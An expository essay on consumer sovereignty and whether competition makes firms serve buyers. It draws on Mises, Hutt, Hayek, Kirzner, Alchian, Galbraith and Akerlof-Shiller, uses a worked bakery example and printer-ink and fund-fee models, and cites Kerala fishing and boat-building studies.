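# Consumer sovereignty and when competition makes firms serve people

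## What consumer sovereignty means and what it requires

Consumer sovereignty is the idea in economics that buyers decide what an economy produces by spending or withholding their money, and that each buyer is the best judge of their own welfare. Economists use it to describe markets as places where producers end up making what consumers want. They also use it as a standard, holding that the right test of any economy is how well it satisfies those wants. Much of the optimism about markets comes from this idea, since a firm that must win customers, workers and investors to survive seems to have no choice but to serve them.

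### Control and welfare

The definition combines two claims that people often confuse, though either can be true when the other is false. The first, the control sense, is that buyers' choices direct production. If people switch from white bread to rye, bakers change what they bake and farmers change what they sow. The second, the welfare sense, is that buyers know better than officials, experts or sellers what will make their own lives go well.

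Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist and lifelong opponent of socialism, wrote in *Socialism* (1922) that businesses are the consumer's obedient servants and will supply "poison and murderous weapons if he wants them". Buyers with that much power control production, but they are not necessarily better off. Mises thought nobody else could judge whether they were. In his view, a friend may correct a drinker's false beliefs about alcohol, but if the drinker knows the effects and still pays for the pleasure, only the drinker's own valuation counts. That claim is separate from the claim that consumers control production. A reader can accept that distillers make what drinkers want and still doubt the drinkers' judgement. The economist Jerome Rothenberg's 1960s encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* allowed that consumers could trade in free and perfectly responsive markets without knowing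 what they truly want.

Consumers can also judge well without controlling what is produced. In Rothenberg's example, a central authority decides for itself what to produce, then sells the output at market-clearing prices. Shoppers may choose wisely among the goods, but they have no say over which goods are made. His more familiar example was commercial television. Sponsors pay for programmes in order to sell their products, so viewers influence the schedule mostly through what they buy in the shops, even though picking a channel may feel like voting for a programme.

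People can even get what they want without choosing it. A planner might use questionnaires or votes to learn what they want, then produce it, and a patient who lets a good doctor choose the treatment is in a similar position. So a market's alignment, the degree to which it produces what people want, is separate from whether its buyers choose freely. Rothenberg still expected alignment and free choice to roughly coincide, because observing what people buy is usually a far cheaper way to learn what they want than asking them.

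Waldfogel (2004) observed that economists' default belief in consumer sovereignty in the welfare sense came mainly from theory. For some economists, the belief did not rest mainly on evidence. Abba Lerner, whose work on monopoly comes up below, recalled in 1972 that he had once told a teacher he wanted something and she had answered that he did not. This hurt him more than a simple refusal would have, because it denied his personality.

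### Where the term comes from

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production" and thought the maxim too obvious to need proof. He was attacking mercantilism, the trade policy of his day, which in his view almost constantly sacrificed consumers' interests to those of producers. Smith meant that production exists to serve consumers, and he complained that they were not in charge.

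The term "consumer sovereignty" came from William Harold Hutt, an economist who trained at the London School of Economics and taught in Cape Town. Desmarais-Tremblay (2020), in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, traces it to a manuscript that Hutt circulated privately in 1931 and then to his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). In the book, the consumer is sovereign as long as he has not given his power to buy or refuse to political institutions for authoritarian use. This is the control sense of the term, presented as an ideal. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumer welfare. Hutt believed that other people shape our tastes, and he found the popular taste of his time appalling. He still wanted society to tolerate it for the sake of liberty, so his case did not depend on buyers knowing their own interests.

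The *Economic Journal*'s reviewer said he could not understand what the phrase meant. Hutt restated it in the same journal in 1940 as the controlling power that free individuals, in choosing between ends, have over whoever holds the community's scarce resources. By this definition, a baker who closes early to go fishing is consuming leisure, not defying his customers. Murray Rothbard objected in *Man, Economy, and State* (1962) that if everything a producer does for its own sake counts as consumption, consumers rule by definition. Yet Hutt, he noted, also treated their rule as an ideal that producers violate when they hold back output to raise prices. Rothbard was right that Hutt was inconsistent, and consumer sovereignty is only worth arguing about if it is defined so that it could turn out to be false.

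The comparison between buying and voting is older than Hutt's phrase. The American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that every penny gives a right to vote, and Mises adopted the comparison in 1922. In *Human Action* (1949), he compared the entrepreneur to a ship's helmsman and the consumer to its captain, because a businessman who ignores consumers' orders loses money until someone more obedient replaces him. Mises thought the market improved on elections, since a minority that loses an election gets nothing, while publishers print lyric poetry for a small readership as well as detective stories for a large one.

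One objection to consumer sovereignty is that people vote with money, which is unequally distributed. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, point out that the richest people get millions or even billions of votes compared with the poorest. Mises conceded the inequality but answered that in a pure market economy wealth is itself the result of earlier votes, and its owner keeps it only by continuing to serve consumers. Even if he was right, spending does not measure what people in general want, because a hungry person with no money casts no vote for bread. Hutt was less comfortable with the inequality. He hoped that the large number of poor buyers, and the falling unit costs of the goods they buy, would lead firms to produce for them. He also wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes, which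 Fellner and Spash read as preconditions for the sovereignty he had in mind.

### Prices in one bakery

A small bakery can explain the few price concepts used in the later arguments. Suppose it sells 100 loaves a day at £2.50 each. Its marginal cost, the cost of making one more loaf, is £2 in flour, energy and labour.

A customer passes over a £1 sliced loaf in the supermarket and buys a £2.50 baker's loaf instead. An economist infers that she prefers the baker's loaf to the sliced loaf plus £1.50. A preference inferred from a person's choices is called a revealed preference. The inference covers only the goods on offer, at those prices, given what she believed about them. It concerns decision utility, which is the weight an outcome carries in her choice, and not experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels as she lives through it.

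Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price. If she would have paid up to £6 for a £2.50 loaf, her surplus is £3.50. Elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when a price changes by 1%. If the baker raises his price by 1% and sells 5% fewer loaves, the elasticity of demand is 5, though textbooks often write it as a negative number. Markup is price divided by marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more loaf. If that cost is £2, the markup is 1.25. The margin is the share of the price above marginal cost, here 20%.

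Elasticity fixes the markup of any firm that sets its price to make the most profit. Lerner published the measure behind this in 1934, when he was still a graduate student:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

If the elasticity is 5, a baker selling 100 loaves at £2.50 has to cut his price by 0.2%, or half a penny, to sell one more. He takes in £2.50 for the extra loaf and loses 50p on the other 100, which leaves £2, the cost of the loaf. At a lower price, another loaf would bring in less than it costs him, and at a higher price he would be missing profitable sales. If the elasticity is 2, the price settles at £4, because selling one more loaf means taking 2p off each of the 100 loaves, and £4 less £2 is again £2.

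| Elasticity | Price when one more loaf costs £2 | Margin | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £2.22 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 5 | £2.50 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 2 | £4.00 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.1 | £22.00 | 91% | 11 |

The elasticities in the extreme rows come from *Measures of market power and ε_D* in the University of Puget Sound's online textbook. A profit-seeking firm won't keep a price at which elasticity is below 1, because it could raise the price, take in more money and bake less.

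Customers lose in two ways when the price rises from £2.50 to £4. The surplus of the customer who would have paid £6 falls from £3.50 to £2, and the baker gains the difference. Another customer, who would pay at most £3, now goes without a loaf that was worth £1 more to him than it cost to bake, and nobody gains that £1. Elzinga and Mills (2011), in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, credit Lerner with seeing that the gap between price and marginal cost, rather than the monopolist's profit, marks the loss to society.

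Where does the elasticity come from? Only partly from how much people like bread. Elzinga and Mills give a version of the condition, which William Landes and Richard Posner brought into antitrust scholarship in 1981, for a large seller among many small ones who take the market price as given:

margin = s / (E + (1 − s) × F)

Here s is the large seller's share of the market, E is the elasticity of the whole market's demand, and F is the percentage by which the small rivals expand when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the bakery sells half the bread in town and the town's demand has an elasticity of 1. If rivals bake 3% more when the price rises by 1%, the margin is 0.5 / (1 + 1.5), or 20%. If their ovens are already full, F is zero and the margin is 50%. The town's demand is the same in both cases, so the margin is higher in the second only because rivals can't bake more.

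A high margin is weak evidence of abuse by itself. If rent and the oven cost £50 a day, the bakery makes no profit by selling 100 loaves at £2.50, 50p above marginal cost. Elzinga and Mills recount a 1995 case decided partly on this point. The US Justice Department's economist put the elasticity for Kodak film at 2 and concluded that its price was twice its short-run marginal cost. The court refused to infer market power, because Kodak had enormous expenses that marginal cost excludes. The problem is greater for software and medicines, since most of their costs are up front. Lerner's measure also ignores quality, so it would be the same for a good loaf and a bad one with the same price and marginal cost.

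Mises counted monopoly prices as the one infringement of the consumer's rule. Rothbard denied that they infringe it at all. He argued that a seller can charge such a price only because customers go on buying, and that if they really objected they could boycott the seller and so make their demand elastic. But the woman who pays £4 shows only that the loaf is worth £4 to her, given what else she can get. If she alone refuses, she goes without the loaf and the price stays the same. Rothbard also asked whether, since buyers always prefer lower prices, the ideal price must be zero. By Lerner's benchmark, the ideal price is £2, or as near to £2 as the seller can charge while still covering the rent.

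### What has to be true

For buyers' choices to make firms serve them, five things have to hold.

1. Buyers know what they want, so that the customer who buys a loaf is not someone who will regret it.
2. They can see what they are getting. If coloured wheat passes for rye, the baker who cheats has lower costs and the same sales.
3. They can leave. Exit, which means going to another seller or to none, worries the baker only if it costs the customer little.
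4. They have rivals to go to, with room in their ovens.
5. They have money to spend.

Consumer sovereignty requires competition, information and money to spend, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another. A sixth bakery does not help a customer who cannot tell rye from coloured wheat, nor do honest labels help a customer who has no money. Rothenberg found the case for leaving buyers to look after themselves persuasive where information is easy to get, competition is strong and mistakes do little damage. Bread easily meets these conditions, since a bad loaf costs £2.50 and the customer knows by breakfast. Houses, company shares and dangerous surgery do not, because a single mistake can be ruinous and the buyer may not get a second try.

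The same logic applies to the bakery's workers. If an assistant can easily take a job down the road, her wage rises towards what her work adds to revenue. If she adds £16 an hour and the next employer is thirty miles away, the baker may be able to keep her for £12. Economists call this power monopsony, and it depends on conditions much like the buyer's: whether another job exists, whether she knows what it is like, and whether she has the savings to live on while she moves. Mises held that employers pay workers exactly what consumers will repay in the price of the product, which assumes that employers have to compete for workers.

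Investors can leave a firm too. In *Economic Freedom* Mises argued that the market forces owners of capital to put it where it best serves the public, and that those who fail to do so lose it to those who succeed. But investors' choices are less closely tied to serving customers, because a lender wants the bakery to make money and will be happier if it can charge £4 than if it has to charge £2.50. Investors push in the same direction as customers only where serving customers well is the most profitable thing a firm can do, and that depends on the five conditions above.

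People who disagree about markets mostly disagree about how often those conditions hold and how long they will last. The most optimistic think the conditions hold well enough that competition makes firms serve people. They also think, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, that competition is how firms find out what people want. More pessimistic observers agree that firms compete hard, but think they do so partly by shaping what buyers want and profiting from buyers' mistakes. Others think markets serve people only while firms depend on them as customers with money and as workers whom nothing else can replace.

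## The case that competition makes firms serve their customers

The strongest defenders of markets argue that competition serves customers mainly by exposing firms' mistakes. They start from the premise that nobody knows in advance what people want or the cheapest way to make it, so firms have to guess. A firm that guesses badly loses money until it changes course or closes. This argument does not depend on businesspeople being kind, or even clever.

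### Prices and scattered knowledge

The argument begins with Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which he wrote against economists who thought a central board could plan production. Such a board could hire experts for their scientific knowledge, but it could not get the knowledge that people pick up on the spot, such as which ship is sailing half empty, which machine stands idle, or whose skills could be put to better use. Statistics would not help much, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

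Hayek used tin to show how prices get round the problem. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, and tin becomes more expensive. A food company that has never heard of the mine puts its fruit in glass instead of cans. Glass then becomes more expensive too, so its other users economise. Thousands of people end up using less of what has become scarce, though only a handful know why.

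In this example, somebody already knows the important fact. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that often nobody knows it until firms compete. He said it would be absurd to hold a race if we knew who would win. The textbook model of "perfect competition" assumes that buyers and sellers already have all the relevant information, which in his view leaves competitors with nothing to do. Real firms find out which goods are worth making by offering them for sale. A baker expects to sell at £4, fails, and changes his plans. Hayek called this negative feedback, which is also how a thermostat works. And once one baker finds a cheaper way to bake, the others have to copy it or lose income, which Hayek thought was a major reason why people dislike competing.

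### Noticing what others have missed

Israel Kirzner, who studied under Mises and taught at New York University, wanted to explain who makes the discoveries. His simplest case in *How Markets Work* (1997) is a good that sells at two prices in two parts of a market because nobody has noticed the difference. An alert person buys at the low price and sells at the high one, which pushes the prices together.

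Kirzner applied the same reasoning to production. Suppose it costs £2 to bake a rye loaf and get it to the customer, including the baker's time, and people in a town without rye bread would pay £3. The inputs are in effect the loaf, so the same thing has two prices. An entrepreneur sees the town's unmet want as a chance to make £1 a loaf. By pursuing it, she draws flour and labour away from uses that customers value less, without needing to know what those uses were.

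A baker who is too optimistic about what will sell finds out quickly, because unsold loaves pile up. Excessive pessimism is harder to detect, since a town can go without rye bread for years if nobody suspects that it would sell. Kirzner relied on the lure of profit to uncover such cases, and thought this kind of competition required only free entry into every market. The previous section listed five conditions, whereas Kirzner's single condition does not require customers to be able to see what they are getting. A defender can answer that customers' ignorance is also a profit opportunity, perhaps for a baker who builds a reputation for honesty, but somebody still has to find a way to profit from it.

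Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian-born economist at Harvard, argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the competition that matters most comes from new products and new methods, which threaten the existence of established firms and not just their margins. He called this process creative destruction. In *Creativity and/or Alertness*, Kirzner (1999) recalled that he had originally contrasted Schumpeter's entrepreneur, who disrupts a settled market, with his own, who brings an unsettled one closer to balance. Someone who opens a bakery in a town without one is Kirzner's kind of entrepreneur, while someone who invents a cheap home bread machine and puts the bakers out of business is Schumpeter's.

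Schumpeter argued that even a monopolist has to worry about what somebody might invent, which gives its customers some protection. That protection depends on the next invention, though, which may take decades to arrive. Schumpeter's views are also awkward for believers in consumer sovereignty, because he thought producers usually start economic change and, where necessary, teach consumers to want the new things.

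### Survival without foresight

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed that much of the argument holds even without alert entrepreneurs. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, different travellers get through, though none of them has changed route.

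In Alchian's model of the economy, firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. An economist can therefore predict how an industry will respond to a change that its managers ignore. If wages rise and every manager says that he has not adjusted his workforce, the firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and be more likely to survive. Alchian then added purposeful behaviour to the model. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some of them copy badly and stumble on something better.

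On Alchian's account, a firm can survive without being good. It only has to be better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins even if the whole field is loafing. A business that has lasted a century may have served its customers well, or it may have been lucky, since a few of the many firms that start could last that long by chance. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

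### The life of a failed loaf

Suppose the baker decides the town would like seaweed bread at £4 a loaf. He leases a second oven for £40 a day, hires an assistant for £110 a day, and spends £1 a loaf on ingredients. He expects to sell 60 loaves a day but sells 25. He tries a smaller batch, then a lower price.

| | Baked | Sold | Price | Takings | Costs | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
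| The plan | 60 | 60 | £4 | £240 | £210 | £30 profit |
| First week | 60 | 25 | £4 | £100 | £210 | £110 loss |
| Smaller batch | 25 | 25 | £4 | £100 | £175 | £75 loss |
| Lower price | 35 | 35 | £3 | £105 | £185 | £80 loss |

After three months the baker gives up the lease and lets the assistant go. A restaurant hires her at the same wage and a pie maker takes the oven. If the baker had been stubborn, his savings would have run out and the same thing would have happened later.

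The baker had to pay his assistant £110 because another employer would have paid about that much, and that employer could afford to because of what its own customers would pay for her work. The baker's loss of £75 therefore means that the assistant, the oven and the ingredients were worth about £75 a day more elsewhere, measured by what people will pay. He doesn't need to know where they were worth more, or why the town dislikes seaweed.

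That reasoning depends on the assistant being able to find other work. If she spends two months unemployed, she bears a cost that does not appear in the baker's accounts. If nobody else in town is hiring, her time was worth less than £110 in other uses, so the baker's loss overstates the waste.

Now suppose that a council kitchen gives the same bread to schools from a budget of £210 a day, and the children leave 35 of the 60 loaves. The kitchen can find this out if a cook counts the leftovers, parents complain or the council runs a survey. But its income stays the same, so it keeps baking the seaweed loaf until someone with authority hears about the leftovers, believes the report and is willing to argue for a change. A count of leftovers also doesn't show what the oven and the assistant could be doing elsewhere. Hayek's more general point was that an organisation can act only on what its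 managers know, while a market can draw on what everyone in it knows.

This also applies to departments inside large companies. A payroll office has no paying customers, and a profitable company can keep a bad payroll office for years. The kitchen has one advantage over the bakery, since it can feed a child who has no money.

### Evidence that competition works

If competition makes firms serve people, most of the benefit of a new product or method should go to buyers rather than the firm that introduced it. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated this division for American business outside farming and for major industries, and concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains to society. In a 2004 version, he put their share at about 2.2% from 1948 to 2001. Suppose a new oven takes 20p off the cost of a loaf. If only one baker has it,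 he can leave his price unchanged and keep the 20p. When his rivals buy the same oven, the bakers undercut one another until most of the 20p goes to customers.

Nordhaus's estimate is strong evidence that competing firms pass on savings. It is weaker evidence that people get what is good for them, because he estimated how the gains from technology are divided, not whether buyers were wise to want the products. The 2.2% figure is also an average over a long period that ended before much of the recent debate about rising markups.

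Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, came closer to observing Hayek's mechanism. From September 1996 to May 2001, he surveyed 300 sardine-fishing units every Tuesday across 15 beach markets in the Indian state of Kerala. Fishermen at sea could not find out prices on shore and had time and fuel to visit only one market a day, so nearly all of them sold at their home market. On 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their catch. At two markets within fifteen kilometres, where the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish. A typical boat that went to Badagara could have earned as much as 3,400 rupees more at one of those markets, after paying about 205 rupees for fuel.

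Mobile phone coverage then reached the coast in three stages, so Jensen could compare places that had just gained service with places still waiting for it. Fishermen with phones called several buyers before deciding where to land, and about a third of boats began selling away from home. In the first region to get phones, the average gap between the highest and lowest price on a given day fell from 7.60 rupees to 1.86, while it fell only slightly in the other two regions. The share of fishermen who failed to sell their catch on an average day fell from between 5% and 8% to almost zero. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, consumers paid 4% less, and consumer surplus from sardines rose by 6%, although that gain was very small relative to a household's total spending.

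The staggered timing makes it hard to attribute the results to a good fishing season or a change in state policy. The technology website ICTworks objected that Jensen generalised from a small area to the whole developing world. Sardines are an unusually favourable case, because they spoil within a day and buyers can judge their quality by sight. The study supports Hayek better than it supports Kirzner. Kirzner's entrepreneurs spot profits that others have carelessly overlooked, but Kerala's fishermen had not been careless. They lacked an affordable way to learn prices at other markets, despite plenty of competition on the beach.

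Competition may help even where nobody keeps the profit. In *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, Bloom, Propper, Seiler and colleagues (2015) studied public hospitals in England. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where they expect a close election, which leaves some areas with more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are run. The researchers used this to separate the effect of competition from other differences between crowded and less crowded areas. An extra nearby rival raised a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations, and more of its emergency heart-attack patients survived.

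Patients in England pay nothing when they are treated in hospital. The government paid hospitals a fixed price for each patient, so hospitals could not compete on price and had to attract patients in some other way. The result is good evidence for competition, but it depended a lot on the payment rules, which were designed so that better care brought in more money.

### When poor service pays

The main gap in the argument is that customers pay for what they think they are getting. In Alchian's account, the firms that survive are those that make profits, however they make them. Where shoppers are easily fooled, a baker who passes off coloured wheat as rye is more likely to survive than an honest one, and other bakers see him prospering and copy him. Selection and imitation then spread the practice through the trade as effectively as they spread good ovens.

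Low-quality producers can also survive without cheating. In *Information, Demand and the Growth of Firms*, Jensen and Miller followed the builders of wooden fishing boats in two Kerala districts, with a census every six months from 1998 to 2004. They began with 143 firms, averaging about two workers each. The best builder's boats lasted 8.1 years on average and the worst builder's 3.6, yet the most expensive boat cost only 15% more than the cheapest. Some fishermen were unknowingly paying nearly twice as much as others per year of use. Over 97% of boats came from the nearest builder, and a fisherman who replaces his boat every few years sees too few boats from other villages to judge how long they last.

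When phones arrived, fishermen began landing their catch in other ports, where they talked to other fishermen about boats. Bad builders lost customers to good ones and closed, and by the end almost 60% of the firms had gone. The remaining firms built nearly as many boats as before, with 10% to 25% fewer hours of labour and at least 30% less capital. The average boat lasted 1.29 years longer, and the price per year of use fell by about 15%.

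The builders who served people badly did go out of business, which optimists can fairly claim as a success. But those builders had lasted a long time, often in firms passed from father to son for generations. No law kept a good builder from selling in the next village, so Kirzner's one condition was more or less met. Building a better boat brought in much more business only after buyers learned which boats lasted. Wide productivity gaps between firms are common elsewhere. Jensen and Miller cite research finding that, in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, firms near the top are about twice as productive as those near the bottom. In India and China the ratio is about five to one. Competition evidently removes weak firms much more slowly than the theory suggests.

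Such findings would not have troubled Hayek much. He thought it unfair to judge markets "from the top down", against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach. He wanted them compared with what people could get by any other available method, particularly if the authorities decided who was allowed to produce. Kirzner similarly complained that critics only have to list the ways real markets differ from the textbook model. Hayek conceded that markets do not generally meet more important needs before less important ones, but he denied that anyone had a better procedure.

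This is a strong argument against central planning. A government board would probably have taken longer than the fishermen to find out whose boats fell apart, and might well have protected the worst builders' jobs. The argument is weaker against more modest proposals, which can keep the market but improve the information or change the rules. For example, English hospitals competed at prices the government had set, and the boat market improved once fishermen could compare builders.

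Hayek also held that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases where it matters, because an observer would need to know beforehand the facts that competition is supposed to discover. He thought people could only compare whole societies, and he believed that those relying on competition had clearly done better. But Jensen and Miller did check in one small trade, boat building. They asked owners when they had bought and replaced their boats, and paid a former insurance inspector to examine new ones. They could then tell which builders deserved to win before most of the customers knew.

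## The case that firms shape wants and profit from mistakes

Kerala's fishermen wanted durable boats before any builder tried to sell them one, and they chose better boats once they could compare them. Critics of consumer sovereignty doubt that most buying is like this. An older criticism is that firms create many of the wants they satisfy. A newer one is that, whatever people want, firms can earn more by exploiting customers' mistakes than by correcting them, even when competition is strong.

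### Wants that depend on production

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith made famous the older criticism, that firms shape people's wants. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), he imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the demons come uninvited, it makes sense to supply the goods, however odd. But if he breeds the demons himself, and feeding them only stirs them up, he might be better off with fewer of them.

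Galbraith thought that in rich societies, wants come to depend on the production that satisfies them, which he called the dependence effect. When one household buys something, its neighbours come to want it too. Firms also advertise to create demand for what they are about to sell. Galbraith did not object to frivolous or even immoral wants if they arose independently, but he argued that nobody can defend production on the grounds that it satisfies wants if production created those wants. A country that produces more may be no better off, since its people now want more too. If he was right, consumer sovereignty in the control sense is circular, because buyers direct producers through wants that the producers have already shaped.

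Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961, in an article that appears in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and thought that only food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before she wrote them, and schools teach children to enjoy poetry. Hayek argued that Galbraith's reasoning would imply that all literature, music and painting are worth very little.

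Hayek also denied that any producer can determine what people want. Every producer tries to, he argued, but so do its competitors, and customers are influenced by their neighbours as well as by advertisements. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could determine wants.

Hayek was right that the origin of a want reveals little about its importance, and one of Galbraith's own examples supports the point. Galbraith compared economists who call for more production to a benefactor who keeps raising money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians need those beds urgently, even though the doctor created the need. But treatment only returns them to the condition they were in before he hit them. Similarly, someone who buys a mouthwash to cure a worry that its advertisement gave him may end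 up no better off than before he saw it, whereas someone who discovers Jane Austen gains something.

Hayek's examples also leave out the profit motive. A teacher who instils a love of poetry earns the same whether or not the pupils ever buy a book, but a brewer earns more by persuading people to drink more, even if the drinking isn't good for them. Rival brewers' advertisements may cancel out when each praises its own beer, but none encourages people to drink less.

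Galbraith later claimed that General Motors, which made about half of American cars, could decide what shape a car should be. David Henderson points out in his Econlib biography of Galbraith that the company's market share had fallen by more than half by 2005. That decline is good evidence that even a giant firm cannot dictate which car people buy. It is much weaker evidence about whether carmakers together taught people to want new cars so often, because drivers who left General Motors could buy from another carmaker. A later section covers measurements of how much advertising changes what people buy.

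### Profitable weaknesses

In *Phishing for Phools* (2016), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that firms can profit from people's mistakes without creating any wants. They use "phishing" to mean getting people to do what is good for the phisherman but not for themselves. In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the argument to a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who told him that psychologists see people as machines prone to error, while economists assume that somebody will take any opportunity for profit. If some errors are profitable, then somebody will profit from them.

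Someone who profits from a weakness in consumers resembles Kirzner's alert entrepreneur, except that she has noticed the weakness rather than an unmet want. The weakness might be present bias, which means giving extra weight to the present over everything later. Akerlof and Shiller's example is Cinnabon, an American chain that sells large cinnamon rolls. In a passage quoted in Econlib's review, they write that if its founders had not had the idea, somebody else would sooner or later have had a similar one. So it does not help much if most businesspeople are decent, because a single one who isn't can exploit the weakness.

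Akerlof's account of the 2008 financial crisis is a stronger example. For most of a century, he said, the firms that asked agencies to rate their securities wanted accurate ratings and did not go elsewhere if the ratings were low. When finance became more competitive, agencies that gave low ratings lost business. The agencies began to systematically overrate mortgage-backed securities, and investors kept trusting the ratings. Competition made the agencies serve their customers, the firms seeking high ratings, rather than the investors who relied on those ratings.

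A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objected that Akerlof and Shiller never make clear what is "good for us", and asked whether every Cinnabon customer is really deluded. The question is fair in Cinnabon's case, since plenty of people enjoy cinnamon rolls without regret. The economist Robert Sugden would go further, since he defends people's freedom to choose even when their preferences are inconsistent. But the objection is weak against the ratings example, because no investor wanted to misjudge a bond. The reviewer also argued that self-interested people, not markets, cause manipulation. Self-interest does supply the motive, but on Alchian's account competition still spreads whatever is profitable.

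A better objection is that, by the same reasoning, competition should also protect buyers. If a mistake loses people money, a rival could point it out and win their business. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about products with expensive supplies or repairs. He expected manufacturers to advertise a lower total cost and take customers from firms that hid theirs.

### The cheap printer and the expensive ink

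Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), explained why that rival may never appear. A shrouded attribute is a cost or feature that many buyers overlook when they choose a product, such as the price of ink for a printer. Over a printer's life, the ink could cost ten times as much as the printer, but in a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought theirs. If every buyer were alert, hiding the price would backfire, because buyers would assume a hidden price was high.

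Suppose a printer costs £100 to make. The ink costs £10 to make and sells for £60, the most customers will pay. Of every 100 buyers, 40 look ahead and avoid the ink, perhaps by printing less or using draft mode, which takes each of them £20 worth of effort. The other 60 compare only printer prices.

The firm makes £50 on each of those 60 buyers' ink, or £3,000 altogether. Its competitors want that money too, so they cut the price of their printers until the profit is gone. Spread over 100 printers, £3,000 pays for a discount of £30 each:

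printer price = 100 − 0.6 × (60 − 10) = 70

An alert buyer therefore pays £70 for the printer and spends effort worth £20, a total of £90. An inattentive buyer pays £70 for the printer and £60 for the ink, a total of £130.

Now suppose an honest rival sells the printer for £100 and the ink for £10. It advertises, at no expense, that its total is £110 and that other firms' ink costs £60. An inattentive buyer who sees the advertisement learns that she could save £20 by switching to the honest firm, but also that she could save £40 by buying the £70 printer and avoiding the £60 ink. So she buys from a competitor, which now loses £30 on her. Educating a customer helps her but doesn't help any firm, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

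The other firms lose £30 on each alert buyer, but they can't turn these buyers away because they can't tell who is alert when they sell the printer. If they raised the price, they would lose the profitable customers as well.

The honest rival's problem goes away if few enough buyers are inattentive:

| Buyers who overlook the ink | Price of printer | Alert buyer's cost | Inattentive buyer's cost | Honest rival's total |
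|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £70 | £90 | £130 | £110 |
| 40% | £80 | £100 | £140 | £110 |
| 20% | £90 | £110 | £150 | £110 |
| 10% | £95 | £115 | £155 | £110 |

The outcome changes when fewer than 20% of buyers overlook the cost of ink. Ink sales then bring in too little money to fund a tempting discount on the printer, so alert buyers prefer the honest firm, as do any buyers it educates. In that case competition works as Shapiro expected, and everyone pays £110.

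Above 20%, the usual signs of a healthy market are misleading. Firms compete hard, make no unusual profit, and return everything they earn on ink to buyers through cheaper printers. Most of the harm is a transfer between customers. Compared with honest pricing, each inattentive buyer loses £20 and each alert buyer gains £20. There is also some waste, because alert buyers go to £20 of trouble to avoid ink that costs only £10 to make. The transfer may well run from less educated buyers to more educated ones. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of American mortgages in which better-educated borrowers paid less, after allowing for the risk of default.

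A hidden charge does not prove that anybody is making a mistake, though. *Nested search* (2026) reviews models in which every buyer is rational, but finding out prices takes time or effort. Firms in these models may delay showing the price or make it complicated, because buyers who find it hard to compare prices are less likely to leave.

### When a better product protects a worse one

In the printer example, competition returns the profits on ink to buyers as a group. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, asked what happens when firms cannot cut the visible price far enough to do this. A 1940 American law stops investment funds from offering discounts to new investors, so a fund can let people join for free but cannot pay them to join. A credit card company that paid people to take its card would attract customers who kept the money and never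 used the card.

Suppose a fund is free to join and worth £30 a year to each investor. It costs £20 a year per investor to run and takes £60 a year in fees that investors overlook. If two such funds split 100 investors equally, each makes £40 on 50 investors, or £2,000 a year. A fund that explained the fees could charge no more than £30, so it would make at most £1,000 even if it won all 100 investors, and neither fund explains them. With ten funds, each makes only £400, so any of them would gain by explaining the fees, and in this case more competitors do help investors.

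Now suppose investors can also buy an index fund, which holds a broad slice of the market. It costs £5 to run, sells for £5 and, like the original funds, is worth £30. Anyone who understands the fees can gain £25 from the index fund, so they would pay at most £5 for an original fund, which costs £20 to run. The managers of the original funds can therefore no longer profit by explaining their fees, however many of them there are. The better product has made it safer for them to deceive the investors who still buy the original funds. Alert investors have moved to the index fund, so they do not push down the original funds' fees.

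A firm that sells index funds has some reason to educate investors, but little if competition has cut its profit to almost nothing. Heidhues and colleagues therefore expect only limited efforts to do so, from firms such as Vanguard that specialise in index funds. Meanwhile, the profits on the worse product attract new firms and pay for advertising and sales commissions, which add to the waste.

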